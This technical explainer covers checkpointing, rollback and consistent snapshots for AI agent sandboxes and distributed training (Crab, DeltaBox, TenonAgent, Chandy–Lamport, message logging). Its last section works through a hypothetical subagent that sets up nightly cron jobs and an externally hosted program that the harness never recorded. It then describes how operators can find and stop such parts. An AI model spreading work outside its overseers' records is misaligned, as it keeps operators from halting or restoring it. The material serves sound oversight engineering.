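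When an agent runs inside its own sandbox, its memory changes on every turn, so Crab excludes it from the check and may restore it to a state several turns older than its files. If the agent wrote "a" to a file on turn 2 and added "b" on turn 3, an agent restored from turn 2 would add "b" again and produce "abb". Crab prevents this by detecting repeated requests and answering them from its log, instead of running the actions again, until the agent has caught up.

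If the agent runs outside the sandbox and the sandbox crashes during a command, Crab restores the sandbox and issues the command again. This works for changes inside the sandbox because the restore has undone them, but a command that had already sent a payment would send it again.

### How well Crab restored the tasks

Wu and colleagues ran their final tests on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench, which requires agents to fix reported bugs in real software projects. For each combination, they chose 100 tasks that the agent had already solved, replayed the recorded runs and caused one crash in each.

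| | Claude Code, Terminal-Bench | iFlow CLI, Terminal-Bench | SWE-agent, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed with the conversation only | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Tasks completed with conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Tasks completed with Crab | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Turns with no checkpoint | 87% | 70% | 75% |
| Turns with a file snapshot only | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| Turns with a full checkpoint | 8% | 5% | Almost none |

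The SWE-bench results show that saving only files can be enough, because the tests check only the final code and the agents rarely started processes that had to survive a crash. On Terminal-Bench, the tests check the sandbox itself, so a missing server can make the whole task fail. An operator who wants to save only files should therefore check whether the agent's later commands or the final result depend on anything in memory.

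Even with a crash in every task, Crab took at most 1.9% longer than a run with no crashes or checkpoints. Restarting crashed tasks took up to 1.67 times as long. With 96 sandboxes on the server, waiting for checkpoints added nothing to the typical task, but it took up at least 3.65% of the running time for one task in 20.

Crab depends on detecting every important change. To test this, the researchers labelled 2,063 turns of one agent by hand and compared the labels with Crab's choices. Crab missed none of the 575 file changes or 99 process changes. It also took 34 unnecessary file snapshots, for example when a turn had written a file and then deleted it. With only 99 process changes in the sample, the true miss rate for them could still be about 3%, and other agents may use processes differently.

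The final tests used replays, so they do not measure how a live model would behave after a restore with Crab. However, a live model should be unlikely to take a detour if nothing is missing.

The same method could let agents undo their own mistakes. In one Terminal-Bench run, an agent spent 17 of its 52 steps cleaning up after failed attempts to start a virtual machine. At one point, a process it could not end was blocking a network port. Wu and colleagues estimate that sandbox rollbacks would have shortened the run from 434 to 307 seconds. They calculated this by replacing the recorded clean-up steps with rollbacks, assuming that the agent would have asked for them at the right moments.

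### How DeltaBox goes back in milliseconds

Crab reduces the number of checkpoints, while DeltaBox makes each one faster. Speed matters most in tree search, where an agent tries several actions from the same point, keeps the most promising result and often returns to an earlier state. Dong and colleagues found that a step in such a search changed only about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the files, but most tools needed hundreds of milliseconds or more for each save and restore.

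DeltaBox keeps files in layers, as containers do. To save the files, it makes the top layer read-only and adds an empty writable layer above it. Later changes go into the new layer, and a rollback switches back to the old set of layers. Standard Linux software fixes the set of layers when it opens the file system and cannot change it while a program has files open. Restarting the agent's process to close those files took between 0.4 and 17 seconds, so Dong and colleagues modified the file system to switch layers while it is in use. A switch during a restore takes about 0.2 milliseconds.

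For the process, DeltaBox uses fork, a standard operation that makes a second copy of a running process. Fork is fast because it uses copy-on-write instead of duplicating all the memory at once. A checkpoint and restore work as follows:

1. When the agent's process has finished an action, it forks.
2. DeltaBox immediately freezes the new copy and keeps it as a template, while the original continues.
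3. CRIU writes the changed memory to disk in the background as a fallback.
4. To go back, DeltaBox ends the current process, switches to the old file layers and forks the frozen template. The template remains available for further rollbacks.

Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with other systems on recorded searches through SWE-bench tasks. The table uses figures from the conference version of their paper, which differ from those in earlier versions.

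| Method | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files and repeat earlier commands | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |
| CRIU with copies of the files | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox, which saves whole virtual machines | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B, on the researchers' own server | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

The 10.83-millisecond save does not delay the agent because DeltaBox saves while the model is working on its reply. In searches that averaged about 26 saves and 28 restores each, saving and restoring took up 41.5% of the running time with E2B and 1–2% with DeltaBox. An agent that restores once after a crash gains little from a faster restore, but it benefits from saving without a pause. At E2B's measured speed, saving after each of the 117 turns in an average Terminal-Bench task would add about two minutes.

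DeltaBox can also start many copies from one template, which is useful for reinforcement learning. Starting up to 64 copies took between 0.55 and 5.1 milliseconds per copy. The copies all run in the same virtual machine, which saves time and memory but isolates them less than E2B's method, which usually gives each copy its own.

The example's agent would not benefit from the fast restore. Fork copies only one process, and only the thread that calls it, so a forked agent would have no copy of the server or the open shell. If extra threads or child processes are running, DeltaBox skips the template and relies on CRIU's copy, which includes them all. When DeltaBox had discarded a template to save memory, restoring from CRIU's copy still took only 9.29 milliseconds on average, partly because CRIU loads most of the memory only when the process needs it. Restoring a larger group of processes may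 take longer.

DeltaBox saves only files in the task folder it manages, so if the package is in a system folder outside that folder, a rollback leaves the package installed. The operator has to put the installation folder inside the task folder or accept that the package will remain.

Templates also use memory. Without a limit, memory use grew to 4.7 times its original size within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can discard old templates. It can also skip the checkpoint after commands that only read data, and run those commands again on a restore. It identifies them from a list that includes "cat" and "grep", and saves normally after any command not on the list. This is more cautious than guessing what an unknown script does, but DeltaBox may save more often than Crab as a result. Dong and colleagues consider the two systems complementary because Crab's checks could reduce how often DeltaBox has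 to save.

### How TenonAgent avoids saving processes

Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *TenonAgent*, take the opposite approach. Their system never copies a running process. It shuts down idle sandboxes to free memory for other agents, and later rebuilds them from a standard image and the saved files. This works only if no later action needs anything that was in memory, so TenonAgent allows a shutdown between two actions only under four conditions:

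- The conversation and workflow state are outside the sandbox.
- Each action runs in a new process and does not depend on processes from earlier actions.
- All changes that later actions need are in designated folders.
- The last action and every process it started have ended, and the controller has recorded the result.

The rule excludes background servers, open network connections, interactive shells and interpreters that keep data in memory between commands, such as a Python session with a loaded table. It also excludes software installed outside the designated folders. The agent in the example breaks the rule with its server, its shell variable and its package, so TenonAgent would leave that sandbox running.

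When the conditions are met, the controller blocks new actions, copies the designated folders to permanent storage and records what it needs to rebuild the sandbox. If any of these steps fails, the sandbox stays in memory. Otherwise, the controller shuts it down. This procedure protects the agent's state from a faulty shutdown but not from a crash, because a sandbox that TenonAgent has kept running may have no recent copy elsewhere.

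In tests with live models, 93.4% of the points between actions met the conditions on SWE-bench, and 100% did on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks. Zhang and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy compared with runs that kept every sandbox in memory. On SWE-bench, TenonAgent shut down sandboxes about 397 times per run, and each shutdown and rebuild took about two seconds.

Those percentages probably overstate how often the rule would hold for other work, because both benchmarks mostly involve editing files and running programs that finish. In *Crab*'s final tests on Terminal-Bench, agents completed 28–42% of tasks when only the conversation and files were restored, which suggests that many of the other tasks needed a live process. One server can also affect many turns. Crab has to copy it again only when its memory changes, but TenonAgent can't shut down the sandbox until the server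 stops.

The speedup can be large when memory is scarce. On a machine with 8 GiB of memory, TenonAgent finished a batch of recorded ScienceAgentBench tasks in 7.9 minutes. With ordinary Linux memory management, tasks failed and had to restart, and the batch took 43.4 minutes. This result shows the value of freeing memory and preventing overload, but not that rebuilding a sandbox is faster than restoring a copy of one.

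Developers can sometimes change how an agent works to fit the rule. The agent in the example could install the package in a designated folder, write TAX_DB to a file that each command reads, and start and stop the server within a single test command. The test orders would disappear whenever the server stopped, so the shop would have to write them to a file or the test would have to create them again.

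## Recording many machines as one consistent state

An operator can copy every machine in a system exactly and still be unable to restore the system, because the copies may be inconsistent with one another. The coding agent in the tax example works with two subagents on other servers, and a large training run uses thousands of machines. In both cases, the machines keep exchanging messages while the operator copies them.

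Suppose two agents pay for their model calls from a shared budget of 150 credits. Agent A holds 100 and agent B holds 50. A sends 30 credits to B at about the time the operator copies both agents.

| When the operator copies A | When the operator copies B | A's copy | B's copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before A sends the credits | After B receives them | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| After A sends the credits | Before B receives them | 70 | 50 | 120 |

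Every copy in the table is accurate, but neither total is right. If the operator restores the copies that total 180, A and B both hold the same credits, and A may send them again. If the operator restores the copies that total 120, the 30 credits are lost because they were still in transit.

### Why synchronised clocks are not enough

Having both machines save themselves at exactly 14:05 does not guarantee that they save at the same moment, because no two clocks agree exactly. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) gives the error of a typical quartz clock as about one part in a million, which can add up to 86 milliseconds a day. Software can correct the clocks regularly, but a small difference always remains, and messages within a data centre can arrive in less time than that.

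Suppose B's clock is one millisecond behind A's and a message takes a tenth of a millisecond. A saves its state when its clock reads 14:05 and then sends the credits. They arrive before B's clock reaches 14:05, so B adds them to its balance before saving its own state. The saved balances again total 180.

A short wait prevents this error. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes a method in which each machine saves its state at the agreed time, then waits for the largest possible difference between the clocks plus the time needed to detect that another machine has failed.

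Even perfect clocks would not prevent the total of 120. If the credits are on the network at 14:05, two simultaneous copies both miss them. The operator also needs to record messages in transit.

### Which events can affect which

Lamport's solution was to define the order of events without using clocks. One event happened before another if at least one of these rules applies:

- Both took place in the same process, and the one came earlier than the other.
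- The one is the sending of a message, and the other is the receipt of that message.
- A chain of such steps leads from the one to the other.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. Lamport also explains "happened before" in terms of cause. An event can affect only events that it happened before, so two concurrent events can't have affected each other, whatever the clocks showed.

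A log sorted by time can mislead readers about what an agent knew when it acted. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) gives the example of a group of agents that review code. One agent runs tests and another decides whether to merge a change into the product. The testing agent first reports that the required checks have passed. It later finds a fault and sends a second report, but the other agent decides to merge before that report arrives, so it cannot take the fault into account. The sending of the second report and the decision are concurrent, but a log sorted by sending time lists the report first, which makes the merge look careless.

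A set of recorded local states is a consistent global state if every message recorded as received is also recorded as sent. The copies that add up to 180 are inconsistent because credits are recorded as received in B's copy but not as sent in A's. The copies that add up to 120 are consistent, since a message can be sent and not yet received, but they are incomplete without that message.

Elnozahy and colleagues note that a checkpoint can leave out messages in transit if the system is built to cope with lost messages, because the network could have lost them anyway. If A keeps a list of unconfirmed transfers and resends them, the copies with 70 and 50 credits are enough, but if A relies on every message arriving, the checkpoint must include the message carrying the 30 credits.

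### The Chandy–Lamport algorithm

Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, showed how a group of processes can record a consistent global state, including the messages in transit, without stopping. They assumed that processes communicate only through one-way channels that deliver messages in the order they were sent. The algorithm uses a special message, called a marker, to separate the messages a process sent before recording its state from those it sent afterward.

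1. Any process can start the snapshot. It records its own state and sends a marker on each of its outgoing channels before it sends anything else.
2. It then keeps a list of the messages that arrive on each of its incoming channels.
3. When another process receives its first marker, it records its own state before it handles any further message from that channel. It records the channel that brought the marker as empty, sends markers on all its outgoing channels and starts a list for each of its other incoming channels.
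4. When a process that has already recorded its state receives a marker on another channel, it closes the list for that channel. The messages on the list are the ones that were in transit.
5. A process has finished when it has received a marker on every incoming channel. The operator then collects the recorded states and lists.

In the example there are two channels, one in each direction. Suppose B starts the snapshot just after A has sent the credits.

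| Event | A holds | B holds | Added to the snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sends 30 credits | 70 | 50 | |
| B starts the snapshot and sends a marker to A | 70 | 50 | B: 50 |
| The credits reach B | 70 | 80 | In transit from A to B: 30 |
| B's marker reaches A, and A sends a marker back | 70 | 80 | A: 70. In transit from B to A: nothing |
| A's marker reaches B | 70 | 80 | B closes its list |

The snapshot contains 150 credits, with 70 at A, 50 at B and 30 in the saved message. To restore it, the operator sets A and B to those balances, then delivers the saved message to B before any new message from A.

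The markers also prevent the total of 180. If A records its 100 credits and then sends 30, its marker is ahead of the 30 on the channel. B receives the marker first and records its 50 credits before adding the 30, so the recorded total is 150.

### A state that may never have existed

The recorded state can be one that the system never passed through. Suppose A starts a new snapshot with the original balances of 100 and 50:

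1. A records 100, sends its marker and then sends 30 credits to B, which leaves it with 70.
2. Before the marker arrives, B sends 20 credits to A, which leaves B with 30.
3. The marker reaches B. B records 30 and sends a marker back.
4. The 20 credits reach A ahead of B's marker, so A records them as in transit.

The snapshot shows 100 credits at A, 30 at B and 20 in transit. The total is correct, but A never held 100 credits while B held 30, because A sent its credits before B sent its own.

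Chandy and Lamport prove that such a state is still one the system could have passed through. They divide the events into "before" events, which happened before their process recorded its state, and "after" events, which happened later. Suppose an "after" event is immediately followed by a "before" event, as when A sends its 30 credits and B then sends its 20. The two events must belong to different processes. The "before" event also can't be the receipt of a message sent in the "after" event, because the marker would have arrived ahead of that message. The two events therefore did not affect each other, and swapping them gives another possible history with the same result. Repeated swaps move all the "before" events to the front, and the snapshot is the system's state right after the last of them.

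In the example, one swap is enough. If B had sent its 20 credits just before A sent its 30, the system would have passed through the recorded state and reached the same balances afterwards.

This guarantee is enough for crash recovery, since the restored agents can't detect the difference. A snapshot can also reveal a condition that never ends by itself, such as a deadlock, in which two agents each wait for the other. If the snapshot shows a deadlock, the agents are still deadlocked when the snapshot is complete. However, the snapshot above is not evidence that A had 100 credits at the moment when B had 30. An investigator who wants to know the real order of events also needs a log.

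*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a consistent snapshot of an agent can still contain flawed work, such as a document that has failed its checks or a plan based on outdated assumptions.

### Where the assumptions hold

The algorithm needs a known set of members, because each process has to send markers on all its outgoing channels and wait for one on each incoming channel. A training cluster normally has one, since the software numbers each worker when the job starts and the list of workers changes only when the job is reorganised. A group of agents may have no such list. A subagent can start another agent on a different server, and if nobody has registered that agent, it never receives a marker and is missing from the snapshot.

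The channels have to be reliable and keep messages in order. Connections inside a cluster generally meet both conditions, but agents may communicate through queues, web requests or email, which can deliver messages late, twice or in a different order. If credits that A sends after its marker arrive before the marker, B counts them before it saves itself, and the total is 180 again. *Asynchronous Checkpoint for Eventually Consistent Databases* (2025) lists several variants of the algorithm for channels without a fixed order. Elnozahy and colleagues describe one in which A attaches the marker to every message it sends after saving itself. B saves itself before it handles the first marked message, whatever order the messages arrive in. B also needs a way to determine when it has received every message sent before A saved itself, for example a count of those messages.

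Every member also has to record its state and forward the markers. The workers in a training job all run the same program, so the developers only have to add the code for this once. An agent from another company may not have that code, and the payment service in the tax example will not save its database when a customer sends it a marker.

The assumption that processes communicate only through channels is perhaps the least realistic one for agents. *CoAgent* (2026) describes two agents that manage the same cluster of servers without exchanging messages. Agent A finds and repairs programs that use a faulty software image, while agent B sets up a small trial version of a service. B reads the image before A repairs it, and A lists the programs to repair before B's trial version exists, so the trial version runs on the faulty image and A misses it. Markers sent between the agents would not have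 separated "before" from "after" in the cluster, because the agents affected each other through the cluster itself.

To cover such cases, an operator has to treat shared files and databases as parts of the system and record the state of each. The same applies to an agent's mailbox. *Position* (2026), a position paper that argues for better control of agents working at the same time, counts the mailbox as part of the shared environment because other agents can write to it. If the operator saves the mailbox with the shared files but saves the agent a minute later, the agent may already have read and acted on a message that the restored mailbox shows as new.

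Software cannot detect some dependencies between computers by itself. In Lamport's example, a person makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who makes a request on another. The friend's request depends on the earlier one, but neither computer has a record of the call. The same happens when an employee reads one agent's report and gives another agent new instructions based on it.

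A shared database can also be in the middle of a change. *Asynchronous Checkpoint for Eventually Consistent Databases* warns that an unmodified Chandy–Lamport snapshot can include changes from unfinished transactions. If the database would later have cancelled such a transaction, a restore must cancel it too.

### Coordinated and independent checkpoints

Chandy–Lamport is a form of coordinated checkpointing, in which the members arrange their checkpoints so that the set is consistent. Elnozahy and colleagues also describe a simpler form that stops all communication:

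1. A coordinator asks every process to save itself.
2. Each process stops, waits until its channels are empty, saves a tentative checkpoint and reports back.
3. When all of them have reported, the coordinator tells them to make the tentative checkpoint permanent and delete the old one.
4. The processes continue.

If one process fails before it reports, the old checkpoint is still complete. The drawback is a pause that lasts as long as the slowest process needs. Processes that have not communicated with the others since the last checkpoint can skip the new one, because their recent work is independent of the others' work. If only three of ten agents have exchanged messages, only those three need new checkpoints.

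With independent checkpoints, each process saves its state whenever convenient, for example when it is using little memory. This suits agents on servers run by different teams, since nobody has to organise a common pause. But after a failure, the operator has to find a set of checkpoints that are consistent with each other, and there may be no recent set.

Suppose the main coding agent and the testing subagent save themselves independently, and every message arrives within a few seconds.

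| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | Both agents start and save themselves |
| 14:01 | The tester sends results |
| 14:02 | The main agent saves itself |
| 14:03 | The main agent sends new code |
| 14:04 | The tester saves itself |
| 14:05 | The tester sends results |
| 14:06 | The main agent saves itself |
| 14:07 | The main agent sends new code |
| 14:08 | The main agent's server fails |

The main agent has a checkpoint from only two minutes earlier, but restoring it sets off a chain of rollbacks:

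1. The main agent returns to 14:06. It has not yet sent the code from 14:07, and its model may now write different code.
2. The tester has received code that no longer exists, so it has to return to 14:04.
3. This undoes the results that the tester sent at 14:05. The main agent's checkpoint from 14:06 includes them, so the main agent returns to 14:02.
4. This undoes the code from 14:03, which the tester's checkpoint from 14:04 includes. The tester returns to 14:00.
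5. This undoes the results from 14:01, which the main agent's checkpoint from 14:02 includes. The main agent returns to 14:00 as well.

All the work is lost even though the agents had saved three checkpoints since the start. This is called the domino effect. To limit it, systems whose processes save checkpoints independently keep many old ones, because any of them might belong to the latest consistent set. N processes can have up to N × (N + 1) / 2 useful checkpoints, according to Elnozahy and colleagues, so 100 agents might have to keep 5,050.

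In a compromise between the two approaches, each agent numbers its checkpoints and attaches its latest number to every message. If an agent receives a higher number than its own, it saves a checkpoint under that number before it handles the message. In the example, the code from 14:07 would arrive with the number 3. The tester's latest checkpoint would be number 2, so it would save checkpoint 3 before handling the code. After the failure, both agents could return to checkpoint 3. The main agent would lose two minutes of work and the tester about one, but the method would require three extra checkpoints.

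### How message logging stops the domino effect

The chain of rollbacks starts because the restored main agent may not send the same code again. If it did, the tester's work would still be valid and the tester would not have to roll back. Message logging makes it possible to send the same code again. Each process records the messages it receives, in order, and after a failure it replays them from its last checkpoint, much as a harness replays a log of model and tool results.

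The log must record every unpredictable event, including each reply from the model, just as a harness's log must. If it held only the tester's messages, the main agent could write different code during replay, and the tester would still have to roll back.

The main choice is when to write the log. Pessimistic logging stores each event before it can affect another process. A process can then always return to the state in which it last communicated, so a failure never forces a healthy process to roll back. Optimistic logging writes events in the background, which causes fewer delays. But if the main agent's server fails at 14:08 before the log reaches the disk, the tester's work depends on an event that nobody can reproduce. The tester is then called an orphan and has to roll back.

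Another method reduces overhead by keeping the log in the sender's memory instead of writing it to disk. The sender stores each message before sending it. The receiver then confirms the message and reports its place in the order of arrival, which the sender adds to the log. If the sender and receiver fail together, the log is lost.

Pessimistic logging seems to suit agents, because their messages are short texts and a model takes seconds to reply, so storing each message adds relatively little delay. Training involves far more data. At two bytes per number, one full set of gradients for Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 GB, and the GPUs exchange new gradients at every step. Saving the weights and optimizer state every hundred steps or so means writing far less data than logging every exchange.

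### Why ordinary training is easier

In synchronous training, the workers add up their gradients at every step in an all-reduce operation. No worker can finish it until all have contributed. The end of a step is therefore a barrier, a point every worker has to reach before any can continue, and no gradients are in transit there. If each worker saves its state after step 400, the copies form a consistent global state without markers or lists of messages, even if the workers reach that point a few milliseconds apart.

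A tool that saves a job from outside must first bring the workers to a point where it can save them all safely. *Singularity* (Shukla, Sivathanu and colleagues, 2022), which describes Microsoft's system for moving training jobs between data centres, explains why the tool can't freeze the workers one by one. Suppose the tool freezes worker 1 after the tenth all-reduce, when worker 2 has already started the eleventh. Worker 2 then keeps waiting for worker 1 and never reaches a point where the tool could save it safely.

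Singularity therefore sends a tiny extra all-reduce ahead of each normal one. It adds up two numbers from every worker. One is 1 if the worker has received a request to stop, and the other is 1 if the worker has learned of such a request in any way. In a job with four workers, the process runs like this:

1. Normally both totals are 0, and the workers continue.
2. Worker 3 receives the request, so the total of the requests becomes 1. The other workers learn from this total that they will have to stop.
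3. All the workers now wait for each all-reduce to finish before they continue.
4. When the other total reaches 4, every worker has learned of the request, and they all stop at the same point.

This takes at most two training steps. For jobs that also split the model itself between GPUs, Singularity makes the exchange only at the end of a step, because messages between parts of the model may be in transit at other times. A large model may need a few more seconds to reach the end of a step, but a checkpoint taken then is smaller. Shukla and colleagues measured less than 3% overhead during normal training, and moving a job took tens of seconds.

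With asynchronous saving, the workers don't have to wait at the barrier until their files are on disk. The checkpoint is still consistent because all its values come from the end of the same step, whenever they reach the disk. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a background service that runs separately from the training program, so the service can finish writing a checkpoint it has already copied even if that program crashes.

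The operator still has to check that every worker has saved its state. If 16,383 workers have saved step 400 but one has failed to, the job may have to return to step 300. Software should keep the old checkpoint until every worker has confirmed the new one, as the coordinator does in the simpler form of coordinated checkpointing. The barrier also covers only the workers that take part in it, so in reinforcement learning, separate servers may still be generating answers when the training workers reach the end of a step.

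### Training without a barrier

Barriers make saving easy, but they let one slow or broken machine delay all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google, removes the barrier between groups of machines. Each group, called a learner, trains its own copy of the model at its own speed. A central program, the syncer, regularly collects parts of the model from whichever learners are available, combines them and sends the result back.

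The experiment simulated failures across 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so a chip failed about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful training, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could drop failed machines and continue. The two methods produced models with similar test results. The largest model had 9 billion weights.

Without a common barrier, there is no moment when every worker has finished the same step and the network is empty. The system therefore takes consistent checkpoints with the Chandy–Lamport algorithm, using channels that keep messages in order. Each worker also keeps a vector clock and attaches it to every message it sends. The clock lists the worker's own step number and the latest step it knows of for each other worker.

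Vector clocks can show whether two copies are consistent. Suppose a learner's copy is from step 40 and lists the syncer at step 38. If the syncer's copy is from step 37, the learner has received something that the syncer has not yet sent, so the copies are inconsistent. They are consistent if the syncer's copy is from step 38 or later and lists the learner at step 40 or earlier.

Agents could also use barriers. A harness could wait until every subagent has finished its turn and delivered its results, then save everything. LangGraph comes close to this, because it resumes a workflow at the boundary between two "supersteps", as Wu and colleagues describe in *Safe to Resume?*. But one slow subagent delays the checkpoint for all the others, and the barrier does not cover agents or services outside the workflow.

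### What happens when only part of a system freezes

Until any of these methods finishes, some machines may be frozen while others are still running. Lamport notes that nobody can tell a failed process from a paused one without measuring real time. In practice, software uses a timeout and treats a process as failed if it has been silent for too long. In the CRIUgpu test with Llama 3.1 8B, the CPU threads stayed frozen for 51 seconds, which is longer than many timeouts.

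Suppose an operator freezes only the server running the testing subagent. The harness waits 30 seconds for an answer, then adds an error to the main agent's conversation. The model may conclude that the tests can't run and choose another plan. When the tester resumes, it sends its results as usual, but the error is still in the conversation. Elnozahy and colleagues recommend that a recovery system hide such timeouts from the sender and deliver the waiting messages once the receiver is back.

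Freezing everything only partly solves this. Timers usually measure real time, which continues during a freeze. After a one-minute freeze, each machine may register no messages from the others in that time and mark them as failed before it reads the messages already waiting.

A freeze can also change which machine is in charge. Suppose three servers keep the agents' session log, and one of them, the leader, sets the order of new entries. It regularly sends the other two a message to show that it is working. If the operator freezes the leader, the other two stop receiving these messages and elect a new one. When the old leader resumes, its memory still identifies it as the leader, and it may accept entries that conflict with the new leader's. To prevent this, such systems usually number their leaders and reject instructions that carry an old number.

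A rollback can defeat that protection. Restoring the servers to a checkpoint from before the election erases their record of having voted, so they can give the same number to a different leader. Any machine outside the checkpoint that still follows the first leader then sees two leaders with the same number.

Finally, the software that manages a cluster often starts a replacement when a process stops responding. In the example, it may start a new testing subagent on another server with the same task. If the operator then unfreezes the old tester or restores it from a checkpoint, both testers send results and may edit the same files. The same can happen to a whole training job. One frozen worker blocks the next all-reduce, the other workers time out, and the cluster manager restarts the job elsewhere from its last checkpoint. If the operator later restores the frozen job as well, both jobs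 may write checkpoints to the same folder.

An operator can avoid most of these effects by working in a fixed order:

1. Tell the cluster manager not to start replacements, and lengthen the timeouts.
2. Bring the system to a barrier, or record the messages in transit.
3. Freeze and save every member, including the cluster manager's own records.
4. Before restoring a member, check whether a replacement exists, and stop one of the two.
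5. Restore the normal timeouts only when all members are running and have read their waiting messages.

Software can also make duplicates less harmful. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system that manages agents as an operating system manages processes, can save an agent with its subagents and their messages, but not tasks that are still running or the state of outside providers. When someone starts a second copy from this checkpoint, it gives the copied agents new identities and discards the model's pending actions, so that the copy doesn't carry out an action that the original may also complete. It also rechecks permissions, so a copy can't regain one that the operator has since withdrawn.

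Google's training system needs less of this care because its design allows for learners that disappear and return. If an operator freezes one of eight learners, the syncer leaves it out and the other seven continue. The frozen learner resumes with old weights and an old optimizer state, then applies the updates it missed. The run is not the same as one without the freeze, but nobody has to start a replacement or restart the job.

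## Finding every process that belongs to the system

Methods for saving several machines together, such as the Chandy–Lamport algorithm, work only if the operator knows which programs belong to the system. A program that the operator overlooks keeps running after the others have stopped and is missing from the restored system.

Suppose the company in the tax example wants to stop its coding agent and save all of it. The harness can list the main agent and the two subagents because it started them. But the testing subagent has also scheduled the tests to run every night at 02:00, and it has uploaded a small program to a web-hosting company to open the trial shop's page once an hour and check that it loads. The harness has no record of either, because the subagent set them up with ordinary shell commands.

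### Listing the processes on one machine

Linux records the parent of every process, meaning the process that started it. An operator can begin with the agent's shell and follow these links to its children, their children and so on. For example, the shell (process 100) might have started a launch script (process 120), which started the trial shop's web server (process 121). As long as all three are running, the operator can find the server two steps below the shell.

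If the script ends first, Linux gives the server a new parent, usually process 1, the first process on the machine, so the server no longer appears under the shell. Many background programs detach like this on purpose to keep running after the terminal closes. An operator who checks only the shell's branch would conclude that the shop has stopped.

Control groups solve this problem. Linux assigns each process to a group, and a new process starts in its parent's group. A process stays in its group when its parent changes, so the detached server still belongs to the sandbox's group. Halting the whole group also stops any process that starts during the operation, which an operator working through a list of process numbers would miss.

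A control group does not cover work that the agent has handed to a program outside the group. For example, if the sandbox shares its host's cron service, which starts programs at set times, the nightly tests will run at 02:00 as a child of cron, outside the sandbox's group. At 14:05 the tests exist only as a line in a schedule file, so the operator has to read the schedules as well as the process list. Database servers and container services can also start programs on an agent's behalf.

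If the sandbox is a complete virtual machine with its own cron service, the operator can halt it from the host without listing the processes inside. This is also safer when a program inside may have gained administrator rights, because such a program can change the software that produces the list. But halting the virtual machine also stops everything else in it, including any other agents that share it.

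### Searching other machines

Once an agent has started work on other machines, no single host shows the whole system, so the operator has to combine several kinds of records, each with different gaps.

| Record | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler records | Jobs and containers started through the cluster's scheduler, with their owner and server | Programs started directly on a server, and jobs under another owner's name |
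| Cloud job lists | Virtual machines, timers and other services in the company's cloud account | Other accounts, other cloud companies and regions nobody searches |
| Network logs | Machines that exchanged data with the agent, including unregistered ones | Parts that have sent nothing yet, and parts that communicate through a shared server |
| Credentials in use | Logins with the agent's keys, from any machine | Parts that use a different key or none |
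| Trace identifiers | The chain of calls that followed from one request | Programs that do not pass the identifier on |

A trace identifier is a random number that the first program attaches to its request. Each program that receives the request copies the number into the requests it sends. A web standard called Trace Context defines a common format for the number. If every service logs it, one search finds all the calls in a run. The nightly tests would not appear in that search, because a schedule starts them rather than a request. Many companies store only a sample of their traces to save space, which is enough for measuring speed but not for finding every part of the system.

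The operator can use each discovery to search for the next. In the example, the network log shows that the tester sent data to the hosting company at 13:20. The operator logs in to the hosting account and finds the uploaded program. If the program's settings contain another key, the operator searches the logs for that key. The operator repeats this process until a round of searching adds nothing new. The system may still have other parts that the searched records don't link to the known ones.

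After finding the uploaded program, the company can delete it if the account's password still works, and can probably download the code. But it can't copy the program's memory unless the hosting company helps.

Model providers may hold unfinished work too. Some accept large batches of requests and answer them within a day, and some run the agent's loop or sandbox on their own servers. Stopping the company's harness does not cancel any of this work, so the operator has to ask the provider for a list of all open sessions and batches under the company's account.

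The provider's records are also a good way to find unregistered subagents, since an agent can't choose its next step without calling a model. If the company blocks its key at the provider, every agent that uses the key stops at its next model call, wherever it is running. Subagents that use another provider or their own model keep running, and so do ordinary programs that don't need a model, including the trial shop and the hourly check.

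### Having the parts report when they finish

Instead of searching for the parts, a developer can design them to keep track of one another. In 1980, Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published an algorithm that detects when a task that has spread from one process to others has finished everywhere. No process needs a list of all the members. Each message requires an acknowledgement, a short reply that confirms it, and the timing of these replies carries the information:

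1. One process starts the task. The others can begin work only when they receive a message.
2. Each process counts the messages it has sent that nobody has acknowledged yet.
3. When a process that is not yet taking part receives a message, it notes the sender as its parent and holds back the acknowledgement. It acknowledges any further messages at once.
4. When a process has finished its work and its count is zero, it sends its parent the missing acknowledgement and no longer takes part. A later message can bring it back, perhaps with a different parent.
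5. When the first process has finished its own work and its count is zero, the whole task is finished.

Suppose the main agent gives the tester a task, and the tester starts a helper on another server. The table leaves out the results the agents send back, which the receiver acknowledges at once.

| Event | Main agent's count | Tester's count | Helper's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main agent sends the tester a task | 1 | 0 | 0 |
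| The tester sends the helper a task | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The main agent sends the helper a file | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The helper already has a parent, so it acknowledges the file at once | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The tester finishes its own work and waits | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The helper finishes and acknowledges the tester's task | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The tester acknowledges the main agent's task | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the main agent's count is zero and its own work is finished, it can detect that nothing is still running. The count could not have reached zero earlier because the tester withheld its acknowledgement until the helper finished.

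The algorithm depends on every process reporting its children. If the tester starts the helper with a shell command and does not count it, the tester acknowledges its task as soon as its own work is done, and the main agent concludes that everything has finished while the helper is still running. If the tester does count the helper, but the helper's server crashes before the helper sends its acknowledgement, the tester and the main agent both wait forever. The uncounted helper is the worse problem for an operator who wants to take a final copy, because nothing seems to be wrong.

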